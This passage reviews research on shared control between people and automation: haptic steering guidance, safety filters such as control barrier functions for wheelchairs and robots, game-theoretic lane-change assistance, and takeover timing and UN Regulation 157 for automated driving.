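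The guidance also pulled drivers back toward the center line, where the obstacles stood. According to Abbink and colleagues' 2011 review, the drivers worked harder to avoid the obstacles and hit more of them than without guidance.

Haptic sharing still produces a compromise. Suppose the driver's arms also act like a spring, with stiffness K_h around the driver's preferred angle θ_h. If we ignore the wheel's own tendency to center itself, it settles at:

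θ = (K_hθ_h + Kθ_ref) / (K_h + K)

This is a linear blend with α = K_h / (K_h + K). If the two springs are equally stiff, the wheel in the obstacle example again settles at zero. But the driver can feel the opposing torque and respond by pushing harder or tensing the arms, which raises α. If K is 0.1 N·m per degree, the driver must apply 4 N·m to hold the wheel at 20° left while the automation recommends 20° right, because the two angles are 40° apart.

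The driver therefore keeps final control only if designers hold the motor's torque below what the driver can overcome. Drivers differ in strength, so a limit that suits one person may be too high for another. Blending needs no such limit, and it works for people who cannot hold a control, such as some users of brain-controlled wheelchairs.

| | Blending in software | Haptic shared control |
|---|---|---|
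| What settles the result | The weight α | The torques on the control |
| Who has the last word | The software, unless the driver can change α or switch the system off | The driver, if the motor's torque is low enough to overcome |
| What the driver feels | Nothing of the automation's command, unless designers add feedback | A torque that grows with the disagreement |
| What the operator needs | Some usable signal | The ability to hold and move the control |

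An advantage of the haptic method is that the driver can feel a disagreement before the car changes course. Agreement is harder to detect because the torque falls to zero as the wheel reaches the recommended angle. A driver who follows the automation closely may feel no more torque than if the system were off. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink raise this problem in their written debate, *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022). De Winter, who argues for traded control, points out that Volvo's Pilot Assist needs status lights, as well as warnings to keep drivers' hands on the wheel.

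### Letting the driver choose a side

Researchers at Delft University of Technology developed a haptic solution to the obstacle problem. When an object appeared in the car's path, their system reduced the stiffness around the steering angle that led into it. In very urgent situations, the stiffness could become negative. If the stiffness K is −0.1 N·m per degree and the wheel is 5° to the left of the collision angle, the motor applies 0.5 N·m to the left. If the driver had started to turn right, the motor would push to the right.

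This leaves the choice of side to the driver, and the system then guides the car along the chosen path. Abbink and colleagues reported in 2011 that drivers in a simulator crashed less often with the system than without support, used less force and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner. If the driver freezes with the wheel near the collision angle, the system can signal the danger by making that angle hard to hold, but the driver must still choose which way to go.

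Ordinary lane changes cause a similar conflict because a system that keeps the car in its lane will resist a driver who wants to leave it. The guidance could turn off when the driver signals, but drivers sometimes forget to signal, and those who do signal lose the guidance until they turn it on again. Another Delft system switched its recommended path to the next lane, depending on the surroundings and on how hard the driver pushed against the guidance. Drivers felt as if they were pushing the car over a small hill, which was less steep if they used the turn signal. They could change lanes comfortably and still benefit from lane-keeping support, but the system had to infer their intention from a push that could have been a mistake.

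### Benefits and costs in driving

The same principle can help drivers control speed. The Delft group built a gas pedal that pushes back harder and becomes stiffer as the car gets closer to the one ahead. It can use the same sensors as adaptive cruise control, but the driver still operates the pedal. The added resistance can discourage the driver from accelerating, but it cannot accelerate the car by itself.

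A road study compared this pedal with adaptive cruise control and manual driving in dense traffic on expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Drivers preferred the haptic pedal to both alternatives. The cruise control switched off at low speeds, so drivers had to keep turning it back on, and they had to brake themselves whenever the car needed to decelerate at more than 2.5 meters per second squared. Abbink and colleagues (2018) attribute the preference mainly to annoyance with the repeated switching.

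This evidence is about convenience more than safety, and it depends on a limitation that carmakers have since removed from many systems. De Winter and colleagues note that newer cruise controls can slow a car to a complete stop. An updated comparison might therefore have a different result.

A more recent test-track study, which de Winter and colleagues also discuss, used the same steering software for traded and haptic control. The software guided the car very close to a parked vehicle. With traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over. With haptic control, they could correct the path while the automation stayed on, but had to work against its torque. They preferred haptic control, although both kinds of intervention could be annoying.

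Guidance that improves steering can also encourage people to take more risks. Melman and colleagues (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, had 24 people drive a simulated 1.8-meter-wide car through a 2.2-meter-wide lane marked by cones. With continuous guidance, their average distance from the center of the lane fell from 8.7 to 7.4 centimeters. But their average speed rose from 105.7 to 113.3 kilometers per hour, which increases the energy of a crash by about 15%. Gradually reducing the guidance between 125 and 130 kilometers per hour prevented the increase in speed, but drivers then lose the help at the speeds where mistakes are most dangerous.

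Guidance can also have after-effects. A driver who has adapted to the extra torque may steer less accurately for a short time after it stops. De Winter cites research in which physical guidance did not help people learn movements and sometimes hindered them. He suggests that haptic guidance could erode driving skills even more than traded control, because drivers would alternate between manual driving and a car whose steering feels different. This remains uncertain because most experiments are too short to show an effect that would take months or years to appear.

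Drivers also dislike some of the torque that commercial systems apply. In a survey, users gave lane-keeping assistance lower trust ratings than adaptive cruise control, partly because it was uncomfortable. Drivers who switch it off lose its benefits.

The choice of stiffness is most difficult in an emergency. De Winter uses a simulator experiment in which a car had to avoid a pedestrian, either by steering automatically or by guiding the driver with weak or strong torque. In some trials, the experimenters made the automation steer into oncoming traffic to test how well people could overcome a dangerous error. From the results, de Winter estimates that if the automation steers correctly 99% of the time and dangerously 1% of the time, 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions with automatic steering, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

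These numbers are a serious objection to keeping the driver involved in every maneuver. When the automation was right, the driver's input could prevent it from avoiding the pedestrian. Earlier in the debate, Abbink treats automatic emergency braking and steering as a separate matter, because they act only in specific situations that develop too fast for a driver to handle. De Winter objects that this merely excludes a counterexample. Abbink's distinction fits the definition of shared control, but a carmaker still has to choose a method for emergencies. The experiment supports automatic steering when sensors can reliably identify the danger and the way out. It provides much less evidence about ordinary driving, where drivers have more time and the automation may lack information about which path they want.

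### Authority that changes over time

Designers can vary steering wheel stiffness with the situation instead of choosing a fixed compromise between weak and strong guidance. According to *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2018), high stiffness improves driving performance but produces large opposing torques, and drivers are less willing to accept it. If the wheel is stiff only when necessary, drivers can steer freely the rest of the time.

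An early Delft system used a 0.7-second look-ahead and increased the stiffness as the car approached the edge of the lane. For example, K might be 0.05 N·m per degree near the center and 0.2 near the edge. A 10° difference between the driver's steering angle and the system's would then require 0.5 N·m of torque near the center and 2 N·m near the edge. Drivers stayed in the lane more accurately and with less steering, but they still steered against the guidance at times because its path did not always match theirs.

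The operator can also initiate a change in authority. In a flight-simulator version of the H-Mode, the system modeled on horse riding, the automation is stiffer in loose-rein mode than in tight-rein mode. A pilot who keeps applying a firm force in loose-rein mode switches the system to tight rein, gaining authority. This avoids the need for a separate button but requires the system to distinguish a deliberate push from a brief correction.

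An assistive walker needs a different approach because its user may be confused about where to go. Andreetto's *Authority-Sharing Control of Assistive Robotic Walkers* describes the FriWalk, a four-wheeled walker with sensors and a computer. The user can select a destination, such as the restrooms, on a tablet. The walker plans a safe path and compares its current heading with the direction it should take. If the difference is small, the user steers. As the difference grows, or if the user is about to hit something, the walker takes over some or all of the steering.

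Andreetto designed several ways to combine human and machine commands for different hardware. One walker steered with its brakes, while vibrating bracelets suggested a direction to the user. Another had steerable front wheels and varied their stiffness to shift authority gradually. Andreetto concludes from experiments that such methods can guide older people comfortably and safely while letting them use the abilities they have.

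A sharp threshold can make control switch back and forth between the user and the robot. If the walker takes control when its heading is more than 30° off and returns it as soon as the error falls below 30°, a user who hovers around that angle could lose and regain control many times in a few seconds, which engineers call chattering. One remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the robot takes control at 30° and keeps it until the error is below 20°. Andreetto developed a control method to prevent chattering in the walker that steers with its brakes.

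Heading error is easy to measure but does not show why someone has turned. A user who has forgotten the way may have the same error as one who has turned to greet a friend, and the walker's response would help the first but obstruct the second. A driver-assistance system can often defer to the driver when the reason for an action is unclear, but the walker cannot always do so, because it is also meant to protect people who do not notice obstacles or remember the route.

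### Anticipating the other side

The rules described so far treat the person's command as an input, but people respond to assistance. A driver who feels the car turning too little may steer harder, and the automation may then correct for that. Designers can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, to calculate the result of these adjustments.

In these models, each side has a penalty to minimize, which usually combines the distance from its preferred path with the effort of steering. Suppose the car adds the two steering commands together. The driver wants to turn 12° left and the automation wants to go straight. Each side's penalty is the square of the difference between the car's actual angle and its preferred angle, plus the square of its own command:

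driver's penalty = (u_h + u_a − 12)² + u_h²

automation's penalty = (u_h + u_a)² + u_a²

The result depends on how each side accounts for the other. In a Nash equilibrium, neither can reduce its penalty by changing only its own command. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads and chooses its command knowing how the other will respond. In a cooperative solution, the two sides minimize a shared penalty, which in this example is the sum of their individual penalties.

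| Method | Driver's command | Automation's command | Car's steering angle | Driver's penalty | Automation's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 8° left | 4° right | 4° left | 128 | 32 |
| Stackelberg, driver leads | 4.8° left | 2.4° right | 2.4° left | 115.2 | 11.5 |
| Cooperative | 2.4° left | 2.4° left | 4.8° left | 57.6 | 28.8 |

In the Nash case, the driver and the automation waste effort by steering against each other. When they cooperate, the car turns slightly more even though the driver steers much less, and both penalties are lower. As leader, the driver in this example steers less because the automation will cancel half of any command, so leading does not guarantee the driver's preferred path.

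A designer can also make the automation adopt the driver's goal. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) describes an earlier lane-change system that reduces steering effort by treating the driver as the leader and having the automation follow the driver's intended path. Another design calculates a Nash equilibrium and shifts authority according to the risk around the car.

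These calculations need estimates of the driver's preferred path and of how much the driver minds effort, and they usually assume that both sides act rationally. Wang and colleagues warn that cooperation can fail if the system misjudges the driver's intention or the driving situation. In the example, if the automation wrongly predicts that the driver will go straight, it will not help with the turn. They also describe a robot controller that compares the person's actual input with the input the game predicts and adjusts the robot's role accordingly. This lets the system respond to an error in its model, but only after the person has deviated from the prediction.

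### Lane changes with an uncertain driver

Wu and colleagues' own method allows for a driver whose behavior changes unpredictably. It models the car's speed during a lane change but not its steering. The car has to fit between a leader and a follower in the next lane. The system adds the automation's acceleration command to the driver's, aiming to change lanes quickly without making the follower brake and accelerate too much.

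The simulated driver switches at random between two modes, one for easy conditions and one for difficult ones. Difficulty increases with speed and decreases with the gap to the car ahead. At 10 meters per second, for instance, the difficult mode begins when the gap is less than about 15.6 meters. The driver pays more attention to reaching a desired speed in easy conditions and to matching the speed of the car ahead in difficult ones. Wu and colleagues fitted this model to recordings of real lane changes on a California freeway. The automation has to estimate the driver's mode and is sometimes wrong, so Wu and colleagues designed a controller that can tolerate such errors.

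In the simulated tests, the leader braked for two seconds and then sped up again. The size of the follower's speed changes divided by the size of the leader's shows whether the disturbance grew as it passed down the line. A ratio below 1 means that it shrank. Over 100 runs, the ratio averaged 1.59 with the driver alone and 0.86 with assistance. In one example run, assistance shortened the lane change from 7.51 to 4.59 seconds.

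This controller supplied about 75% of the total control effort, and it often accelerated when the driver braked or braked when the driver accelerated. Wu and colleagues therefore designed a second version with a penalty for intervention. As they increased the penalty, the automation's share fell to less than 43%. The ride became smoother for the person changing lanes, but the maneuver took longer, and at the highest setting the follower's speed varied more than with the original controller. They found the best balance at moderate settings, where lane changes took 6 to 6.35 seconds on average.

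They also ran the second version on recorded traffic. In one case from the California data, it completed the lane change in 5.08 seconds, while the simulated driver alone took 6.17. The disturbance ratio fell from 2.28 to 2.02, so the follower's speed still varied about twice as much as the leader's. In two other cases, they compared this version with cars that controlled their own speed and steering under a driver's supervision.

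| Case | Time, automation only | Time, shared control | Disturbance ratio, automation only | Disturbance ratio, shared control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts closer to the follower | 7.17 s | 5.90 s | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Starts closer to the leader | 9.27 s | 6.26 s | 0.65 | 0.94 |

Shared control was faster in both cases but absorbed less of the disturbance. Two cases are too few to show that it would usually be faster. The automated cars also used a different strategy, mainly following the leader without adjusting the gap to the follower, so a fully automated system using the shared-control strategy might have been just as fast.

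Wu and colleagues tested this system only with a simulated driver, which reacts to speeds and gaps but cannot feel the automation's command or decide to resist it. They treat the driver's authority as preserved when the automation contributes a smaller share of the effort, but a driver might object strongly to a small acceleration at the wrong moment. Because the system adds the driver's and the automation's commands in software, a real driver could press the brake and find that the car slows less than expected. Experiments with people would be needed to learn whether that driver would accept the help, brake harder or switch the system off.

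## How the machine blocks unsafe commands

A safety filter is software that checks each of the operator's commands before it reaches the motors. It passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible, a principle engineers call minimum intervention. Blending, by contrast, can change harmless commands too. One advantage of a safety filter is that it may not need to know the operator's goal. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) gives the example of someone in a powered exoskeleton who just wants to wander around. The software has no goal to infer but could still prevent a fall.

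### A wheelchair and a wall

The designer first defines a set of safe states, where a state includes speed as well as position. A wheelchair moving at 0.8 meters per second toward a wall 5 centimeters away can no longer stop in time. Engineers call this an inevitable collision state. The safe set has to exclude such states so that, from every state in the set, at least one available command will keep the machine in it.

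Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the set with a function *h*, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Many times a second, the filter solves a small optimization problem:

minimize (u − u_h)², subject to ḣ ≥ −γh

Here u_h is the operator's command, u is the command that goes to the motors, ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes, and γ is a positive constant. If there is always an available command that satisfies the condition, *h* is a control barrier function. The condition lets the machine approach the edge of the safe set, but more slowly the closer it gets.

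For a wheelchair driving straight at a wall, *h* can simply be the distance *d*. If the chair closes in at speed *v*, the distance shrinks at that rate, so ḣ = −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −γd, or:

v ≤ γd

Suppose γ is 0.5 per second and the user pushes the joystick for 0.8 m/s.

| Distance to wall | Speed limit | Speed of the chair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s, as commanded |
| 1.6 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s, as commanded |
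| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

The user can still back away at any speed, because the rule limits only movement toward the wall.

Older conditions were either too loose or too strict for this purpose. One from the 1940s applied only at the edge of the safe set, so a filter based on it could let the chair drive at full speed until it touched the wall. Some later versions required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which would stop the chair from ever getting closer to the wall.

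The choice of γ depends on how hard the chair can brake. A chair that follows the limit exactly decelerates at γv, which is 0.4 m/s² at a speed of 0.8 m/s with γ = 0.5. With γ = 2, the filter would not intervene until the chair was 0.4 meters from the wall, but the chair would then have to brake at 1.6 m/s². If it can't brake that hard, the designer needs a smaller γ or a safe set that accounts for stopping distance.

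### Drawing up to a table

The same rule gets in the way when the user wants to pull up to a dinner table. With γ = 0.5, the chair takes about four seconds to go from 40 centimeters to 5 centimeters from the table, however hard the user pushes, and in theory it never reaches the table. If the designer adds a 20-centimeter margin to allow for sensor errors, the limit becomes v ≤ 0.5(d − 0.2), and the chair can't get closer than 20 centimeters. A user may also want to touch a desk or bed gently, which the filter would treat as a collision.

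The designers of the NavChair, a powered wheelchair that used sonar to detect obstacles, met this problem in the 1990s. In the mid-1990s paper *NavChair*, Levine, Bell and Koren list obstacle avoidance and close approach as separate modes that cannot operate together. Doorways also needed their own mode. A later paper, also titled *NavChair* (Simpson, Levine and colleagues, 1998), reports tests with an able-bodied driver. In door mode, the chair got through an 81-centimeter opening, the minimum for wheelchair access in US federal buildings, on 70% of attempts. Without assistance, it could pass through a gap of 63.5 centimeters, its own width.

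In a slalom test, the standard avoidance mode reduced the average speed from 0.76 to 0.61 m/s and increased the smallest clearance from 53 to 59 centimeters. Simpson and colleagues note that they designed the chair for people who might otherwise be unable to drive one, so comparing it with a skilled driver is a demanding test. *SWADAPT1*, a pilot study of a wheelchair module with 23 participants, found fewer collisions with assistance but no significant difference in satisfaction.

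Separate modes also bring back the problem of working out what the user intends. Sensors can detect a doorway but not whether the user wants to go through it, and some users cannot operate an extra switch to select the mode. The NavChair team tried shifting the joystick's resting position slightly and measuring how the user responded. In preliminary tests with two people, a single response distinguished driving in an open room from driving in a hallway with 80 to 94% accuracy.

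Another option is to change how the speed limit depends on distance. Levine and colleagues based the limit on the square root of the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. A limit of √(2ad), where *d* is that distance, lets the chair brake at a constant rate *a*. With *a* = 0.4 m/s², the chair can still move at 0.57 m/s when it is 0.4 meters from the table, so it would arrive within a couple of seconds instead of creeping forward. Imperial College London describes the ability to reach the boundary of the permitted region safely as a key advantage of its own shared-control method. However, the chair has less room to recover from an error, and the software would still need to know that the chair should approach a table closely, unlike a wall.

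### Switching control near danger

A switching controller leaves the user in full control until the situation becomes dangerous, then replaces the user's command with its own. In *Shared-Control for the Kinematic and the Dynamic Models of a Mobile Robot*, Jiang, Di Franco and Astolfi developed one with smart wheelchairs in mind. It prevents chattering with two thresholds, the remedy described earlier for the assistive walker. The thresholds are speeds that depend on the distance to the obstacle. With one choice of settings, at half a meter from an obstacle, the controller takes over at 1 m/s and returns control to the user below 0.33 m/s.

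Jiang and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the robot stays in the permitted region and the user's commands pass unchanged while it is in the safe part of that region. They treat the robot as a point and assume that it can measure its distance from obstacles.

Late intervention gives the user the most freedom beforehand, but it can cause a jolt. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) warns that applying a condition only at the boundary can make the controller's output jump and leave the controller sensitive to sensor noise and model errors. A barrier function avoids this by slowing the machine gradually, which means intervening earlier.

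### Simulating thousands of futures

For a complicated machine, it may be hard to write down a suitable *h*. Broad and colleagues instead used model predictive control, which simulates the results of possible commands over a short period ahead. At each step, their software tried about 10,000 commands, rejected those that led to a failure in the simulation, and chose the remaining command closest to the user's. It learned from data how the machine moved, so the designers did not have to supply the equations. A graphics processor allowed it to repeat the calculation 60 to 100 times a second.

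Twenty people tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled balancing robot and a simulated race car. They could drive however they liked but had to keep the robot upright and the car on the road. Each person drove each machine ten times with assistance and ten times without, in an order that varied between participants. A run ended at the first failure, or after 20 seconds for the robot and 30 for the car.

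With assistance, participants completed significantly more runs safely and lasted significantly longer before failing. They generally preferred having assistance and reported little frustration. The benefit was larger for the balancing robot than for the car, perhaps because people already had experience with cars. On average, 50% of the robot's sampled commands were safe at any moment with assistance, compared with 28% without it. For the car, the figures were 35% with assistance and 38% without it, so assistance did not keep the car further from danger.

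The software did not guess the user's goal, but it judged each command as if the user would hold it nearly constant for the whole simulated period. If a wheelchair user swung toward a wall before turning sharply away, the software might therefore block the first movement, even though the complete maneuver was safe.

### Smoother filters and robot arms

The filter in *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) checks whether the best available driving could still keep the car safe after the driver's current command, so a risky-looking command can pass if there is time to recover. A neural network learned to estimate this from 12.8 million steps of simulated driving. The filter then picks the command closest to the driver's that does not reduce the estimated safety too quickly.

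One study compared a filter that intervenes gradually with one that used the same neural network but took over completely at the last moment. In a realistic racing simulator, 83 people drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with one of the filters or no filter, and another five minutes without help. The gradual filter intervened for more of the driving time (30.3% compared with 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305, where steering runs from −1 to 1). Drivers felt more in control with the gradual filter and were more satisfied. How often a filter intervenes is therefore a poor measure of how much authority the driver has lost.

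The gradual filter also led to significantly fewer failures than driving unaided, but not significantly fewer than the last-moment filter. The reduction in collisions with the other car was not statistically significant. Oh and colleagues warn that long-term use might make drivers depend on the filter and hinder their own skills.

Other recent work applies filters to robot arms, where blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one, just as averaging two steering commands can steer a car into an obstacle. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) filter the command after blending in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*. They compared this method with a controller that penalized closeness to obstacles but could accept some of that penalty to follow the command more accurately.

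In simulation, the filter made contacts shorter and shallower but did not eliminate them. Around a shelf, the arm averaged 16.8 collisions with the filter and 19.3 with the penalty. Among moving obstacles, it averaged 2.1 with the filter and 1.6 with the penalty. Guler and colleagues attribute the remaining contacts to the computer's separate time steps and approximate calculations, so even a rule that the software treats as absolute can fail in operation. The filter also made the arm's joints move less smoothly.

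Ten people then used a virtual arm to put cubes in a basket. Assistance without the filter tended to increase collisions, and adding the filter reduced them. Collisions were fewest when the filter was used without any other assistance. Participants were split between those who preferred filtered assistance and those who preferred no help at all.

Designers can also restrict an arm with virtual fixtures, which are software boundaries that keep a tool out of a region or guide it along a path, much as a ruler guides a pencil. Rajapakshe and colleagues' tube for loading a washing machine is similar. In surgery, a fixture might surround an artery. If it acts as a spring on a haptic control, a boundary with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter gives way by 1 centimeter when the surgeon pushes with 10 newtons, which could be too much. A fixture based only on position also does not account for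 momentum, so it suits slow tools better than fast vehicles.

### What the proofs assume

Ames and colleagues prove that a machine that starts in the safe set will stay there if its controller always satisfies the barrier condition and its commands do not jump suddenly. If noise pushes the machine out, a controller that satisfies the condition brings it back. For example, a wheelchair that is 10 centimeters inside its safety margin has a speed limit of 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05 m/s, so it must back away at 5 centimeters per second or faster.

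This guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine. Suppose the chair is on a slope and rolls 0.05 m/s faster than commanded. If the user keeps pushing toward the wall, the chair settles 0.05/γ, or 10 centimeters, beyond the edge of the safe set, where the filter's backward command cancels the extra speed. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, in general, disturbances reduce the guarantee to staying within an enlarged set. Designers can add a margin to compensate, but that keeps the user further from the table. A guarantee for Oh and colleagues' filter would also require proof that the neural network's estimates are valid, but they rely on its very low failure rate in tests.

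The filter also depends on accurate sensor data. If a camera misses a glass door, the filter can satisfy its condition at every step while the chair drives into the glass. If a sensor overestimates every distance by 10 centimeters, the chair stops 10 centimeters too late.

The filter must also make an assumption about how other people move. If a pedestrian walks toward the chair at 1 m/s, the gap closes at v + 1, and the rule becomes v ≤ 0.5d − 1. The chair must stop when the pedestrian is 2 meters away and reverse at 0.5 m/s when the gap is 1 meter. If a wall is behind the chair, it may have no safe command left. *SC3BF* (2026) proves that a filter for a vehicle avoiding moving obstacles can always find a command within its safe set, given suitable settings and known limits on the obstacle's speed and the vehicle's own speed and controls. The proof does not cover an obstacle that moves faster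 than the assumed limit.

A filter that makes very cautious assumptions can make the machine useless. In a race, any car alongside could swerve into the driver's car, but a filter that guarded against this would make overtaking impossible. For this reason, Oh and colleagues did not train their filter to expect a hostile opponent, and they accepted that they could not guarantee it would prevent collisions in a race.

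### Proofs that include the person

The wall rule needs no model of the wheelchair user, because it limits whatever command arrives. But it guarantees only that the chair will not hit the wall, so a chair that never moves would satisfy it. To prove that the chair will reach a destination, the designer has to assume something about what the user will do. *Provably Correct Shared Control for Human-Embedded Autonomous Systems* (Topcu, 2018) describes a five-year research project whose questions include what "provably correct" should mean for a system with a person in it.

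Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) propose a method based on probability in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*. In their example, a wheelchair has to cross a room to an exit without hitting a robot vacuum cleaner that moves at random. They divided the room into an 8-by-8 grid and asked five people to steer the chair in a simulation. They used each person's commands to estimate how likely that person was to choose each direction in each situation.

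A model of one participant predicted that the person's commands would bring the chair safely to the exit with a probability of 0.546. The designers required at least 0.7, so a "provably correct" chair could still fail up to 30% of the time. Their software found the smallest change to the person's choices that would meet the requirement, changing no command's probability by more than about 0.03.

Stricter requirements can take more control from the person. In a second example, an operator directed a drone between areas while avoiding enemy aircraft. When the required probability was 0.7 and the drone had an average of 80 time steps to reach the next area, the largest change was 0.054. When the required probability was 0.9 and the drone had only 20 steps, the largest change was 0.598. In some situations, the drone would therefore behave very differently from how the operator intended.

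These proofs are only as reliable as their model of the person. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that 1,060 demonstrations from a person are needed to be 99% sure that the estimated probability of success is within 0.05 of the true value. Even then, the calculation assumes that the person always tries to complete the task safely and behaves the same way with assistance as without it.

People often change how they drive when they have assistance. Some participants in Broad and colleagues' study deliberately drove at the edge of safety to test the assistance, but were much more cautious without it. Drivers in the steering-guidance experiment described earlier went faster when they had help. To correct a model of the person for these changes, designers would need new data collected with the assistance running, rather than more data from unassisted driving, and would need to repeat the collection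 as people get used to the assistance. Where possible, it is safer to prevent collisions with a filter that works for any command, and to use the model only to estimate how well the person and the machine will do the task together.

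## How control passes from machine to person and back

A safety filter leaves the operator in charge and acts only near danger. In traded control, the automation often does the whole task until it reaches something it cannot handle, and then the operator has to take over. The transfer lasts only a few seconds, but it tends to happen when conditions are getting worse and the operator is busy with something else.

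### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself on a highway at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) while the driver reads a message. Road works block the lane ahead. The automation has to detect that it is approaching a situation it can't handle, then issue a takeover request, such as a sound, a vibration in the seat or a message on the dashboard. The driver looks up, works out what is happening, puts hands and feet back on the controls and decides what to do. Control passes when the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. If the driver doesn't respond, the automation needs a fallback, such as stopping the car.

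If the car is traveling at 30 m/s and a map shows the road works from 2 kilometers away, the driver can have more than a minute's warning, and the automation can plan the transfer. If a camera first detects the barrier at 200 meters, the driver has less than seven seconds, and the transfer is urgent.

The operator can also start a transfer, for example by braking. This is easier in one respect, because the operator already has a reason to act and is ready to. But the automation then has to treat a movement of the controls as deliberate, when sometimes the movement is accidental.

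### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times. Takeover time was measured from the request, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. People took 0.87 seconds on average in one experiment where they only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds in another where the request started a 60-second countdown.

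Drivers generally take over more slowly when they get more warning. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton that gives average takeover times for the four most common warning times. The last two columns of the table below apply those averages to a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s and does not slow down until the driver takes over.

| Warning time | Average takeover time | Distance left | Braking needed to stop |
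|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 56 m | 8.1 m/s² |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 59 m | 7.7 m/s² |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 99 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 119 m | 3.8 m/s² |

Drivers given three seconds' warning reacted fastest but would need emergency braking on a dry road, while those given seven seconds could stop with moderate braking.

A designer also has to allow for drivers who are slower than average. With seven seconds' warning, someone who takes twice the average time has only 28 meters left and cannot stop. Zhang and colleagues found that the average time and the spread rise together, so conditions that slow the typical driver also produce more very slow ones. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individuals may take much longer than average, and that collisions happen in the extreme cases.

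Zhang and colleagues analyzed the data in three ways and got consistent results. Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the request used sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers were also faster if they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment, so the average times are probably somewhat shorter than they would be in ordinary driving, where someone's first request might come months after buying the car. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow response cannot hurt anyone.

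The data also mix how quickly drivers can take over with how quickly they choose to. People who took 19.8 seconds of a one-minute countdown could probably have acted sooner, but they had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates ability from motivation. As a rough guide, less than seven seconds of warning is too little for a fully distracted driver, according to one earlier review they cite, and ten seconds is enough, according to another. At 30 m/s, a car travels 210 meters in seven seconds and 300 meters in ten.

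### Touching the controls and driving well

A driver can look back at the road and take the wheel before understanding the situation. Someone who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into an occupied lane has a short takeover time. Martens and Zhang point out that the meta-analysis measured the time of a takeover but not its quality. Measuring quality requires other data, such as how hard the driver brakes, whether they check the mirrors before changing lanes, and how steadily the car stays in its lane afterwards.

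One of the reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues associated longer warnings with slower but better takeovers. A carmaker that tried only to shorten takeover times could therefore make its system worse, for example by using an alarm that startles drivers into acting before they have looked around.

The automation could keep control until it has evidence that the driver is ready. Sensors can detect hands on the wheel, and a camera can check where the driver is looking. Neither shows whether the driver has noticed a motorcycle in the next lane. Waiting for more evidence also uses up distance, so this check works best when the warning comes early.

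### When no request comes

Automation can request a takeover only if it detects that it has reached its limit. In a silent failure, it makes an error without alerting the operator to take over. For example, software might follow an old lane line that road workers failed to remove. It could detect a broken camera, but it may not detect a problem when the camera shows the wrong line clearly.

Suppose the error turns the car 1° away from the direction of the lane. At 30 m/s, the car drifts sideways at about half a meter per second. If it starts 0.8 meters from the edge of the lane, it crosses the line in about 1.5 seconds. A driver who notices immediately but takes three seconds to respond will already be well into the next lane, and one who is reading may not notice at all.

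In some of the experiments in Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers received no request to take over and had to respond to an event on the road. They were slower on average than drivers alerted by a sound or vibration. Averages may understate the danger, since a driver who never intervenes has no takeover time.

In many cars, the driver has to catch failures that the system gives no warning of. The UN rules for driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, treat these systems as Level 2 on a widely used scale of driving automation. At this level, the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver remains fully responsible for driving and must watch the road continuously. Attention tends to fade during this kind of monitoring, so it is a weak safeguard against such failures.

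### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars, buses and trucks that keep to their lane without further input from the driver. They may do so only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), added provisions for lane changes and fallback maneuvers.

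The driver has to activate the system, which then performs the driving task in the driver's place. It must handle all situations, including failures, and avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and requires one for two kinds of event:

- **Planned events**, which the system knows about in advance, such as a highway exit.
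- **Unplanned events**, which it does not know about in advance but which are very likely to happen at some point. Examples are road construction, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck.

When the system issues a transition demand, it must suspend any built-in display the driver is using for something other than driving. A film on the dashboard screen would stop, but the rule does not apply to a phone in the driver's hand. The system must also operate equipment that helps the driver resume control, such as the wipers, lights and demister.

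The system must carry out a "minimum risk maneuver" if the driver does not take over or if there is a severe failure. The regulation lists possible stopping places, including the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs ten seconds and 150 meters to stop from 30 m/s. Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous, so this maneuver only makes sense if continuing would be worse.

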